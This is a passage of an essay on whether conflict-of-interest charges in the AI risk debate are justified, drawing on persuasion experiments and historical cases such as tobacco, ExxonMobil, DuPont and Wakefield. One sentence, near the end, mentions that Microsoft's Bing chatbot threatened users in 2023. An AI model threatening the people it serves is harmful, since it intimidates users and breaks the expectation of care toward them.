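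Most of these experiments compare companies with governments or universities. Philanthropists like Moskovitz and Tallinn, whose money worries critics of AI risk advocates, fall into neither group. The closest case may be economists whose political allegiance is known. Trust in a paper about abortion and women's earnings fell by 32 percent when an economist who had donated to Republicans reported the finding that suited Republicans, and by 19 percent when one who had donated to Democrats reported the finding that suited Democrats.

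### Suspicion as a reason to check

A charge can also make people look harder at the evidence. Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Beware of vested interests*, tested this in Germany with a made-up controversy over banning chocolate milk from school canteens. Participants saw a table of results from a memory study and a tweet that misread it. The tweet came from a university scientist, a health insurance spokesman or a lobbyist for a chocolate milk producer, and argued for or against the drink.

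In earlier studies, between 30 and 40 percent of people read this kind of table correctly. In the paper's example, 98 people recovered on drug A and 49 did not, while 63 recovered on drug B and 21 did not. Drug A looks better because 98 is the biggest number, but only two thirds of its patients recovered, compared with three quarters on drug B.

Participants read the table better when the lobbyist argued for his company's product than when he argued against it. The direction of the argument made no such difference for the scientist or the insurance spokesman. When participants realised that a source had misused the figures, they trusted that source less, whichever of the three it was, but they thought only the lobbyist had done it on purpose. Participants' suspicion was useful here because it led them to check the evidence, which they could do because it was on the same screen. Viewers rarely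 have the evidence in front of them when someone on television accuses Andreessen or Amodei of a conflict of interest.

### Do people discount too much?

Barrios and colleagues calculated how much a perfectly consistent reader's trust should fall, using a model that amounts to the likelihood-ratio calculation. They took their figures from research on quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. Papers on this subject with central-bank authors report larger effects than others.

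Suppose a reader thinks a policy has a 50 percent chance of working. An unbiased study would report an effect 80 percent of the time if the policy works and 5 percent of the time if it doesn't. A positive result is therefore 16 times as likely if the policy works, so it raises the reader's belief to 94 percent. Now suppose a conflict of interest leads researchers to report an effect in half the cases where an unbiased study would have found none. They will report one 90 percent of the time if the policy works and 52.5 percent of the time if it doesn't. A positive result is then only 1.7 times as likely if the policy works, so it raises the reader's belief to only 63 percent.

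A reader who knows that 60 percent of papers in the field have authors with such a tie, but not whether this one does, should start with about 76 percent confidence. Learning of the tie should lower that to 63 percent, a relative fall of 16 percent. In the survey's closest case, the economist who had testified for the government, trust fell by 8 percent when the disclosure left out the pay and by 21 percent when it mentioned it. The 16 percent fall lies between these two figures, so by this measure people respond about correctly.

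The match is weaker than it looks, because the 8 and 21 percent figures depend on how the team converted words into numbers. When they had a language model do the conversion, it put "somewhat" at 50 percent instead of 20. Comparisons between disclosures are safer, since the same conversion applies to both.

In the same model, learning that the foot powder study was fabricated should take the reader from 94 percent back to 50, because a fabricated study would have reported the effect whether or not it was real. The strong bias in the example above lowers belief to 63 percent, about 70 percent of the drop that fabrication causes. If the financial tie turned only one in ten null results into a positive one, belief would fall to 85 percent, about a fifth of that drop. People who treat a consultant like a fabricator are therefore right only if consultants nearly always find what their clients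 want. Participants had no information about how often consultants do this, and the two criticisms had statistically indistinguishable effects.

Audiences probably over-react when told only that a financial tie exists. Their clearer mistake is failing to tell weak charges from strong ones unless someone explains the difference. When given details, they reacted more strongly to a funder's right to review the work than to a larger fee, and more strongly to a result that suited the funder than to one that didn't.

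Audiences may also go too far by treating a speaker's tie as evidence that a claim is false, when it usually only cancels the support the speaker's word gave the claim. Barnes and colleagues did not ask what people thought of each claim before any scientist had vouched for it, so their results can't show whether the charge only cancelled the effect of the scientist's word or turned people against the claim itself.

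### Experiments on AI

No published experiment seems to have given people the same statement about AI while varying whether an AI company, a safety group or a donor paid the speaker. Doherty, Goodman and colleagues (2026) report the closest evidence, a Politico poll, in *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas*. According to TokenPost, the pollster Public First surveyed 2,035 American adults in April 2026. Voters were less likely to support candidates aligned with groups that wanted weaker AI rules than candidates who favoured stricter oversight, and 41 percent thought special interest groups had too much power. But the comparison varied the groups' goals and not their funding, so people who simply prefer strict rules would have answered the same way without suspecting anyone's motives.

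Other surveys measure people's existing trust in AI companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses answers from 1,099 Americans in 2023 to examine whether this trust predicts support for slowing AI development. Respondents in these surveys don't hear an accusation, and their distrust of the companies could result from wanting slower development as easily as cause it.

The experiments on foot powder, economics papers and chocolate milk also presented each participant with one suspect speaker at a time. In the AI debate, people hear the charge against both camps, often in the same week. If they discount both sides equally, they may keep the opinion they had before. If they believe only the accusation against the camp they already dislike, as Kahan's experiment on global warming suggests they might, the accusations will push people further apart.

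## Past cases in which such accusations were settled

The experiments on audiences measured which charges persuade people. Judging which charges are justified requires looking at old disputes in which courts, archives or later science showed whether the accused had misled the public. Tobacco is the best known, and critics of AI companies often cite it, while others cite the history of nuclear power. In other disputes a self-interested company was right about a danger, and in one a doctor took money while warning of a danger that did not exist. These cases suggest six tests that anyone can apply to either camp in the AI debate.

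### Cigarettes and lung cancer

By late 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. On 14 December (Tobacco Tactics, *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*) or 15 December (PBS, *A Council of War*), the heads of all but one of the big American cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, and in 1954 they published a full-page "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers. In it, the companies said that there was not enough evidence to blame smoking for any disease, and that they would pay for independent research and publish the results. The government later called both claims fraudulent, according to *The United States Government's Racketeering Lawsuit against the Cigarette Industry* (Gottlieb, Sweda and Guardino, 2005).

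The companies' obvious financial interest did not make the statement false, and in 1954 the science was not quite settled. In the government's lawsuit, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists reached a consensus only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964. The companies' lawyers used this point, and one argued that it had been reasonable in the 1960s to say that nobody had proved the link.

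The companies' own files contradicted that defence. Kessler found that they had privately recognised the growing evidence before 1964, and that in the 1950s they had begun a joint campaign to deny a link that their internal documents acknowledged. The private-record test checks whether private documents contradict what the speaker says in public. It was debatable whether a sensible person could have doubted the link in 1955, but the documents could show whether these companies doubted it.

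The most famous of the files is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests, because it shows that a cigarette company wanted a controversy but not what its managers believed. In 1969 an employee of Brown & Williamson proposed printing defensive text in the company's advertisements. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes the memo's best-known line, "Doubt is our product", and the reason given for it, that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. But the writer also hoped that a controversy would let the company put across "the real facts about smoking and health", which someone who sincerely believed that cigarettes were safe could have written.

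Other documents are better evidence of what the industry believed. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the same company's general counsel, summarised the Surgeon General's coming report and weighed the damage it might do to the industry. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats his memo as a sign that top executives already knew of the dangers. In a 1972 memo that SourceWatch quotes, Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, told the institute's president that for nearly twenty years the industry had relied on "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

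### Who directed the research

The research committee presented itself as a sponsor of independent science, but Hill & Knowlton ran it. The Parrot and the Igloo, a set of notes for a book on climate denial, quotes a Brown & Williamson information sheet from the 1960s that called a proper separation between the firm and the committee "virtually impossible". According to Tobacco Tactics, the industry's lawyers at Covington & Burling said in 1963 that most of the committee's research was broad and basic and was not designed to test the "anti-cigarette theory".

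A scientist with a committee grant could therefore do honest work on some other question and publish whatever they found, and the tobacco companies would still get what they had paid for. Brandt (2012) argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* that the industry's whole programme depended on creating such ties with academics.

Lawyers steered some of the research directly. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used leaked company papers to examine the lawyers' part in choosing projects. Kessler wrote, in a passage that Discover's *Seven Days to Go* reprints, that lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake". This is the basis for the control test, which is whether the funder could shape, suppress or punish what the recipient says. A grant from a funder with no such power is still a conflict of interest, but a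 much milder one. Readers in the experiments on economics papers drew the same distinction when they penalized a company's right of review more than a large fee.

The committee's scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, believed that cancer was largely hereditary long before the cigarette companies hired him. By the timing test, which is whether someone held a view before being paid, he did not sell his opinion. The companies are not cleared, however, because they could look for a distinguished man who already held the opinion they needed.

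### What the court had to prove

Kessler found that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than fifty years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported, and that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents. But she upheld the fraud charges in "most, but not all" of the areas the government had alleged. Although the companies had a good motive to avoid marketing less hazardous cigarettes, she found no proof that they had deliberately chosen to do so. The government had argued that selling a safer cigarette would amount to admitting that ordinary ones were dangerous.

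In *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2009), the D.C. Circuit upheld the companies' liability for the conspiracy but vacated parts of the remedy. To decide whether a company meant to deceive, the court said, judges look at the state of mind of the particular employees who made, ordered or approved a statement. They may infer it from circumstances, including a pattern in the company's own research. A half-truth can be fraud if the speaker means it to create a false belief, so casting doubt on the health charge "without actually denying it", as Panzer put it, did not protect the companies. The government also did not have to prove that any smoker had acted on the statements, because mail and wire fraud law punishes the scheme whether or not it succeeds.

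The companies' later behaviour also matters, because almost anyone can be wrong about a new hazard and an early mistake is poor evidence of bad faith. In the passages that the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids quotes, Kessler found that most of the defendants were still making fraudulent denials in 2006, four decades after the Surgeon General's report. She ordered them to publish corrections, which ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. The accuracy test therefore covers both whether the factual claims are true and whether the speaker corrects them after a refutation.

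### Reviews of passive smoking

It was harder to determine whether secondhand smoke harms non-smokers, because the effect is smaller and studies of it disagree more. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. (Deborah Barnes is not the Barnes of the foot powder experiments.) Two trained assessors rated the quality of each article without knowing who wrote it or what the study's hypotheses were. The study counted authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they had taken its money or participated in activities it sponsored.

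Of 106 reviews of passive smoking, 39, or 37 percent, concluded that it was not harmful, and authors affiliated with the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those 39. A BMJ news item, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, reports that these 29 made up 94 percent of all reviews by affiliated authors, which implies that there were 31. Of the 75 reviews by other authors, 10, or 13 percent, concluded that passive smoking was not harmful.

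The odds that an affiliated review would find no harm were 29 to 2, and for the others 10 to 65. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 94. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the ratio was 88.4. The 95 percent confidence interval was very wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, because only two affiliated reviews concluded otherwise, but even at the low end the odds were about 16 times higher for affiliated reviews. None of the other factors they tested predicted the conclusion.

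These figures also allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. Health authorities now agree that passive smoking is harmful, yet affiliated reviewers called it harmless 94 percent of the time. Even if they always called a harmless exposure harmless, the likelihood ratio of their verdict could not exceed 1.07. A reader who began with even odds that passive smoking was harmless should have moved to 52 percent at most. The same verdict from an author without ties could have carried a ratio of up to 7.5, enough to move that reader to 88 percent. The calculation is rough because the reviews covered various illnesses, but it shows why the comparison test, which checks whether comparable people without the tie say the same thing, is so useful.

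The comparison does not show whether the industry changed its reviewers' minds or found people who already agreed with it. Philip Morris did look for such people. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* describes its plan for regional teams of "independent" experts, overseen by a coordinating scientist and American lawyers. The distinction matters a good deal for each reviewer's reputation but hardly at all for readers of the reviews, because a panel picked for its opinion is as uninformative as one paid to change it. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them, so readers at the time could seldom take the funding into account.

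A figure for a whole group also doesn't prove an accusation against any one member. The statistician P. N. Lee, a consultant to the tobacco industry, argued in the 1980s that passive smoking had at most a small effect on the major smoking diseases, and perhaps none. He defended this conclusion in *Passive smoking* (Lee, 1986), a letter to the British Journal of Cancer. Peto and Doll (1986), in *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply*, thought that passive smoking probably raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 20 to 50 percent. Lee's pooled estimate from the published studies was about 30 percent, which is within their range.

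The two sides agreed on the arithmetic but disagreed about what might have distorted it. Peto and Doll complained that Lee and his co-authors had discussed only the biases that would exaggerate the danger, although bias could run in either direction. Checking Lee's figures would have turned up no errors, but knowing about his consultancy would have given readers a reason to look for what he had left out. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, criticised Lee's later book for not mentioning the consultancy.

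Some researchers whom nobody regarded as speaking for the industry also had doubts about the harm from passive smoking. *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, which an accused dissenter wrote in his own defence, cites John Bailar, a prominent epidemiologist who wrote in 1999 that nobody yet knew accurately how much, or even whether, passive smoking raised the risk of coronary heart disease. A recent reanalysis, *Health effects associated with exposure to secondhand smoke*, still found considerable inconsistency between studies and rated the evidence weak by its conservative standard, but concluded that exposure is harmful and matters greatly for public health. The industry's reviewers were wrong that there was no harm. Critics who said only that its size was uncertain had a better case, and a reader could not have told the two groups apart by checking for ties to the industry.

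### ExxonMobil's forecasts

The case against ExxonMobil also depends on a difference between the company's internal work and its public statements, and here part of the difference can be measured. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by the company's scientists. Twelve of these documents contained a total of 16 global temperature forecasts, dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the forecasts, usually with outside academics, and had taken the other four from published work.

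The team counted a forecast as accurate if the difference between it and the warming that followed was small enough to be chance at the 95 percent level. On the simplest comparison, the trend in temperature over time, 10 of the 16 forecasts passed (63 percent). Some documents had several forecasts for different amounts of carbon dioxide, and when the team counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 passed (83 percent). A second comparison adjusted for how much the drivers of warming had actually changed, and 75 percent passed on either way of counting.

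Supran and colleagues also gave each forecast a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and one less accurate than the no-warming forecast scores below zero. The average was 67 percent, and the models that the company's own scientists had worked on averaged 72 or 75 percent, depending on the comparison. The forecasts that James Hansen of NASA presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent on the temperature trend. The average ExxonMobil forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent scientists were predicting.

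Meanwhile the company told the public that such forecasts were unreliable. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that the science was too weak to support reasonable predictions. In 2007 the company wrote on its website that gaps in climate models made it very hard to say how much of the recent change was due to people. In 2013 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, still spoke of uncertainty over the main causes.

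Some public statements contradict the company's files more clearly than others. Its scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would first become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. A statement in 2000 that science could not yet confirm such warming falls within that range, but Tillerson's remark came eight years after that range ended. The company's internal memos with forecasts date from 1977 to 1985, so the executives who later spoke for it had not always received them. However, the company's scientists kept publishing similar forecasts until 2003.

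The accuracy figures also depend on hindsight, since nobody in 1982 could know that a forecast made that year would earn a skill score of 82 percent, and an executive might honestly have distrusted it. But the figures do rule out the defence that the company's own science gave it special reasons for doubt. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran called the study the "nail-in-the-coffin" of ExxonMobil's claim that critics had accused it falsely. That is too strong, because the study measured the quality of forecasts, not the beliefs of executives. Unlike in the tobacco cases, the courts have not settled the matter. In 2019 a New York judge rejected a narrower claim, that the company had misled investors about how it accounted for future climate costs.

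The accusers disclosed their own interests. Supran and Oreskes had given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and had supported divestment campaigns, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped fund the study. A reader who rejects ExxonMobil's public statements because of its financial interests would have to reject the paper for the same reason. But the internal documents and temperature records are public, and the method came from earlier work on other models, so even a hostile reader can redo the calculations.

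### DuPont and Philip Morris support regulation

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, then spent a decade arguing that the evidence was not good enough. In September 1986 it came out in support of international limits, which governments agreed on a year later in the Montreal Protocol.

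DuPont had a commercial reason to change. It had worked on substitutes, on and off, since the 1970s. They would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal. If CFCs were restricted, a company with DuPont's laboratories could expect a large share of the new market. Some European officials suspected that the Americans wanted limits for this reason.

The hazard from CFCs was real. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and measurements in 1987 tied it to chlorine from CFCs. Molina and Rowland later shared a Nobel Prize for their work on ozone depletion. DuPont's self-interest explains its position both before 1986, when it was wrong about the danger, and afterwards, when it was right. Anyone who dismissed the company's claims because they served its interests would have been right in the first period and wrong in the second.

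The direction test is whether a position helps or hurts the interest said to be behind it. DuPont's case shows that applying the test requires detailed knowledge of a company's business. Limits on CFCs hurt a company that sells CFCs and help one that sells their replacements, and in 1986 DuPont was about to start selling replacements. Its change of position was still incomplete in early March 1988, when its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, the company promised to stop making CFCs. DuPont corrected itself late, and the new evidence and new products arrived so close together that the timing test cannot separate their effects.

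Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, began supporting regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) around 2000. In 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which restricted advertising, banned words like "light" and "low tar" on packets, banned most flavours apart from menthol, and required federal permission for new products. The company's rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris had about half the market, and limits on advertising and new products hurt well-known brands least.

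Internal documents released through litigation show that Philip Morris planned how to influence the rules on tobacco products. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute* traces the company's dealings with a committee that was advising the FDA on supposedly less harmful products. Philip Morris approached the committee on the advice of lawyers and consultants and delivered carefully prepared messages. The tobacco companies were satisfied with the committee's report and looked for ways to use its regulatory principles for their own ends.

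But health groups, including the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, also wanted the law. They were Yandle's Baptists, and they were right about the danger of cigarettes. The private-record test is easy to misread here, because the documents reveal commercial aims but don't suggest that the danger was invented. To show capture, an accuser must also examine which clauses of the law protect Philip Morris and whether those clauses help smokers.

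### Andrew Wakefield

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a British doctor, published a paper with colleagues in the Lancet on 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, and suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might be involved. Vaccination rates in Britain fell. The vaccine's makers profited from saying it was safe, and many parents distrusted them for it.

The journalist Brian Deer reported in 2004 that Wakefield had been working for lawyers who were preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers, and that some of the children in the paper were also part of the lawyers' project. The payments to Wakefield, which he had not disclosed to the paper's readers, turned out to exceed £400,000. The money came from people who would gain if the vaccine was dangerous, so he had the same kind of incentive as a cigarette company's consultant, except that his was to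 exaggerate the harm rather than play it down.

Research by people without ties to either side, rather than evidence about money, settled whether the MMR vaccine was harmful. A Danish study published in 2002 followed more than 530,000 children and found that autism was no more common among vaccinated children than unvaccinated ones. Other large studies agreed. The children's private medical files later turned out not to match what Wakefield's paper had reported, and some of the children had shown signs of developmental trouble before the injection. Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation in 2004. In 2010 the British medical regulator found him dishonest and struck him off, and the Lancet retracted the paper. Wakefield has never accepted that he was wrong.

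The timing makes it less clear how much the lawyers' money influenced Andrew Wakefield. He had published work suggesting a link between measles vaccine and bowel disease in 1995, before the lawyers hired him in 1996, so part of his suspicion was apparently his own. His claim about autism came later. An early conviction can make a person sincere but also careless with evidence, and a paying client who shares that conviction is unlikely to point out the carelessness.

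### Documents that happened to surface

Most of what is known about the cigarette companies' private opinions comes from leaks and lawsuits. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that served Brown & Williamson, stole some of the papers. PBS recounts that lawyers leaked them to Congress and that a professor in San Francisco received them from an unknown sender calling himself "Mr. Butts". *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) drew on these and on the private papers of a former officer of British American Tobacco. Lawsuits forced the companies to release far more, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million tobacco company documents.

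Relying on famous cases creates a selection problem. To know how good a test for manufactured doubt is, one needs to know how often guilty firms fail it and how often innocent firms do. Famous cases mostly provide evidence about the guilty firms. *The science of spin* lists American football and brain injury, the insecticide DDT, opioids and asbestos as further examples of manufactured doubt, and such a list leaves out companies that were wrongly accused. Their cases are also likely to be less well documented, because people don't steal files or sue for decades to prove that a firm was honest.

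The false alarm rate of the private-record test is unknown, and it is probably not small for big organisations. Any 14 million documents from an industry will include something that looks incriminating. Suppose that 95 of every 100 guilty companies have such a memo, and so do 50 of every 100 innocent ones. Finding one then multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.9. The test is much stronger when the documents form a pattern over years and come from the people who approved the public statements, which is roughly what the appeal judges asked for in the tobacco case.

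A lack of incriminating documents does not prove innocence either. In 2004 the court sanctioned Philip Morris for destroying evidence, and the U.S. Department of Justice quotes its finding that eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level" were involved. Other campaigns may have stayed hidden for longer. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* used internal papers to show that the sugar industry had set up a foundation in 1943 to fund research that would help it, eleven years before the cigarette companies' committee started work in 1954. That year the committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett.

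### The cases against the tests

Somebody stood to gain in every one of these disputes, so having a profit motive did not distinguish the honest parties from the dishonest ones. The makers of the MMR vaccine and the cigarette companies both sold a product, denied that it caused a particular harm, and would have lost a lot of money if the public had stopped believing them, but only the cigarette companies were lying. In both cases, the financial interest was a good reason to look further.

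Comparing claims with the views of people who had no stake worked best. Those views contradicted the affiliated reviewers, ExxonMobil's public statements and Wakefield, and supported DuPont once the company accepted that CFCs were dangerous. This test works only when there are enough competent people without a stake and they have reached a view, which they had not quite done about smoking in 1954. Private records could work earlier, and in the tobacco case only they showed bad faith in the years before consensus. The tobacco industry's control over research explained how it could sponsor real scientists and still mislead people. Timing and direction were easier to apply but less reliable. Little passes the timing test, and DuPont in 1986 can pass or fail the direction test depending on which of its products is considered.

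These are seven hand-picked episodes, and the table can't give error rates. It shows where each test had something to work on.

| Case | Private records | Control by funder | Comparison with untied people | Timing | Accuracy | Direction | What proved true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette companies from 1954 | Contradicted public denials | Strong: lawyers and a PR firm steered research | Most scientists disagreed with them by 1964 | Some hired scientists already doubted the link | False, and uncorrected for decades | Helped sales | Hazard real, deception proven |
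| Reviews of passive smoking, 1980–95 | Show that Philip Morris recruited "independent" experts | Varied by author | 94% of affiliated reviews found no harm, 13% of others | Unknown for most authors | Wrong on harm, partly right on uncertainty | Helped the industry | Hazard real but small for each person |
| ExxonMobil | Forecasts contradicted later public doubt | Scientists could publish, executives spoke differently | Independent forecasts matched the internal ones | No help, since the interest never changed | Public doubts aged badly | Helped sales | Hazard real, lawsuits unsettled |
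| DuPont before 1986 | Not decisive | Governments led the main research | Scientists increasingly disagreed | No help, since the interest never changed | Wrong, and corrected late | Helped CFC sales | Hazard real |
| DuPont from 1986 | No known contradiction about the hazard | Governments led the main research | Scientists agreed | New evidence and new products came together | Right about the hazard | Hurt CFCs, helped substitutes | Hazard real, company also gained |
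| Philip Morris and the 2009 law | Showed commercial aims | Lobbied an advisory committee, did not run it | Health groups wanted the law, rival companies did not | Changed sides about 2000 | Right that smoking needed rules | Restricted its advertising, protected its lead | Hazard real, company also stood to gain |
| Wakefield | Medical files contradicted his paper | Lawyers paid him and knew some of the families | Large studies found no link | Part of his view came first | False, and he never corrected it | Helped the lawyers who paid him | No hazard of the kind he claimed |

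## Tobacco and nuclear power as rival analogies

Both sides of the AI risk debate use historical analogies to accuse each other. Critics of the industry compare AI companies with cigarette companies, which hid a danger they knew about. Sceptics of AI risk compare AI with nuclear power, which they see as a clean, safe technology that frightened activists and overcautious regulators stopped. The tobacco analogy, if it holds, is a reason to suspect people who ask for more evidence before regulating, while the nuclear analogy would be a reason to suspect people who raise the alarm.

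### Big Tobacco and Big Tech

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared how tobacco and technology companies pay for university research. Their title plays on Project Whitecoat, Philip Morris's scheme for recruiting friendly scientists. From the literature on tobacco, they identified four things the tobacco companies wanted from universities: a responsible public image, a say in universities' decisions, influence over what scientists studied, and contact with academics already sympathetic to them. They looked for a counterpart to each among technology companies.

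Some of the parallels with tobacco are close. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to study AI's influence on society, much as the cigarette companies had set up their research committee. The human rights group Access Now later left the partnership because it saw no sign that membership had changed the companies' attitudes. Leaked documents also showed that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. The control test is meant to detect this kind of interference, although it is less surprising for an employer to steer its staff than for a funder to steer a professor.

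Abdalla and Abdalla also counted financial ties among 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They recorded who had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. They then counted any financial tie, including a doctoral fellowship, internship or consulting job, at any point in a career. The table leaves out professors whose websites gave too little information.

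| Professors | Received a grant or award | Had any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

For grants and awards, 118 of the 267 professors were unclassifiable, so the true share could be anywhere from 29 to 73 percent. Professors who had written about AI ethics were no more likely to have taken a company's grant than AI researchers in general, so the count is not evidence that the companies were courting ethicists in particular. The larger difference in the last column amounts to about three people.

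Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged most of the limits of their tobacco comparison. The four elite universities they studied can't represent all of academia. They also could not show that any company meant to influence research, because they lacked the kind of documents that lawsuits forced cigarette companies to release, which are the only reason historians know what those companies intended. They called the analogy "polarizing and imperfect", since most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and deaths from smoking are much easier to identify than harm from an algorithm.

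They used the analogy anyway, partly because tobacco provokes a "negative gut reaction". Academics who read early drafts had been defensive about their funding, and mentioning cigarettes made them think harder. This explanation is candid, but it is also a reason to be careful with the analogy. Cigarette companies earned that reaction by lying for decades, and the analogy directs it at technology companies before anyone has shown that they did the same.

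The count is also little help in judging who is right about catastrophe, because it includes people in both camps. Hinton worked for Google until 2023, and the list of 14 companies includes Element AI, which Bengio cofounded. By this measure, the two best-known scientists warning about AI are as compromised as the people they disagree with. Mohamed Abdalla disclosed that he had also interned at Google.

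People in the industry use the tobacco comparison too. Abdalla and Abdalla cite Tim Kendall, a former Facebook executive, who told Congress in 2020 that Facebook "took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook". He was talking about product design, so his remark is not evidence about research funding. In a television interview in November 2025, Amodei warned that AI companies could end up like cigarette and opioid makers, who knew of dangers and kept quiet. The comparison flatters a company that talks about danger as much as Anthropic does. It also gives outsiders a standard to hold Anthropic to, because its chief executive can hardly object when people ask to see the company's internal test results.

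### Demands for evidence in 1965 and 2024

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made the tobacco comparison through a quiz. They printed three short passages with the subject blanked out and asked readers to guess which came from the AI debate. One was from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, another from a 1990 paper in which the physicist Fred Singer argued against action on global warming, and the third from a 2024 letter about SB 1047 by Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress. All three passages came from people who thought there was too little evidence to justify action.

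The passages are hard to tell apart. But anyone who thinks a warning is premature will say similar things, including people who turn out to be right. Doctors who defended the MMR vaccine against Wakefield could have supplied a fourth passage. The quiz's historical examples all come from people who were wrong, so it has the same selection problem as any list of famous scandals. A few pages earlier, Casper and colleagues had warned against "jumping to conclusions from quotes out of context".

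They end with a remark by S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco, helped with its campaign of denial and later broke with the company. He called a demand for scientific proof "usually the first reaction of the guilty". Green knew from experience how the guilty react, but innocent people probably also start by demanding proof.

Casper and colleagues' better argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, for example, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because registering large models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers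 would produce the missing evidence.

Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. A clean record can mislead too. They note that the Challenger space shuttle had flown nine successful missions before it exploded.

It may be fairer to judge people who call for "evidence-based" policy by whether they support collecting the evidence. Seventeen academics who published a well-known call of this kind in 2024 asked for more research and suggested registering and testing models. Casper and colleagues thought the academics' milestones were too vague to act on, and found that five of the seventeen had not disclosed ties to companies. Someone who says that nobody knows enough, but opposes every rule that would let people find out,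 is much more like a cigarette company.

Even this check can go wrong, since a small company might oppose process rules purely because of their cost. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most expensive things on their list. That is a good answer for those three companies, but it will not persuade sceptics, who complain that big companies can afford such rules and their rivals can't. Another worry is that reporting duties will lead to harsher rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded legislators, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information.

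### Oreskes on technology companies

Naomi Oreskes, who helped popularize the phrase "merchants of doubt," has been more careful about AI than many people who borrow it. She discussed AI in *Weaponizing Uncertainty* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*, whose hosts campaign on AI risk. One host said that after employees left OpenAI with safety concerns, the company declared its belief in a "science-based approach" to AI risk, which he took as a way of dismissing them as science-fiction fans. Oreskes answered that the phrase makes her nervous because it could be an excuse to delay regulation, but that she would need to know who was using it and what they meant.

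She was harsher about the parts of the AI industry that resist regulation altogether, which she called "really scary and really bad". She compared AI with the chemical industry and hardly mentioned cigarettes. Chemicals transformed textiles, medicine and much else, mostly for the better, but some did serious harm, and makers such as DuPont kept quiet about what they knew. She wanted rules for AI like the Montreal Protocol, starting with the least regulation likely to work, which governments could tighten or loosen as they learned more.

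Oreskes's account of the original merchants of doubt, four Cold War physicists, also complicates the accusation that AI sceptics have been bought. She and Conway found from the physicists' private papers that they were motivated by ideology. They feared that if the government could restrict smoking or pollution, it would go on to control everything else. An investigator who looked only for payments could have misread them. Andreessen's writing about AI repeatedly appeals to freedom and progress, and he may well be sincere, but sincerity would not distinguish him from the physicists as Oreskes describes them.

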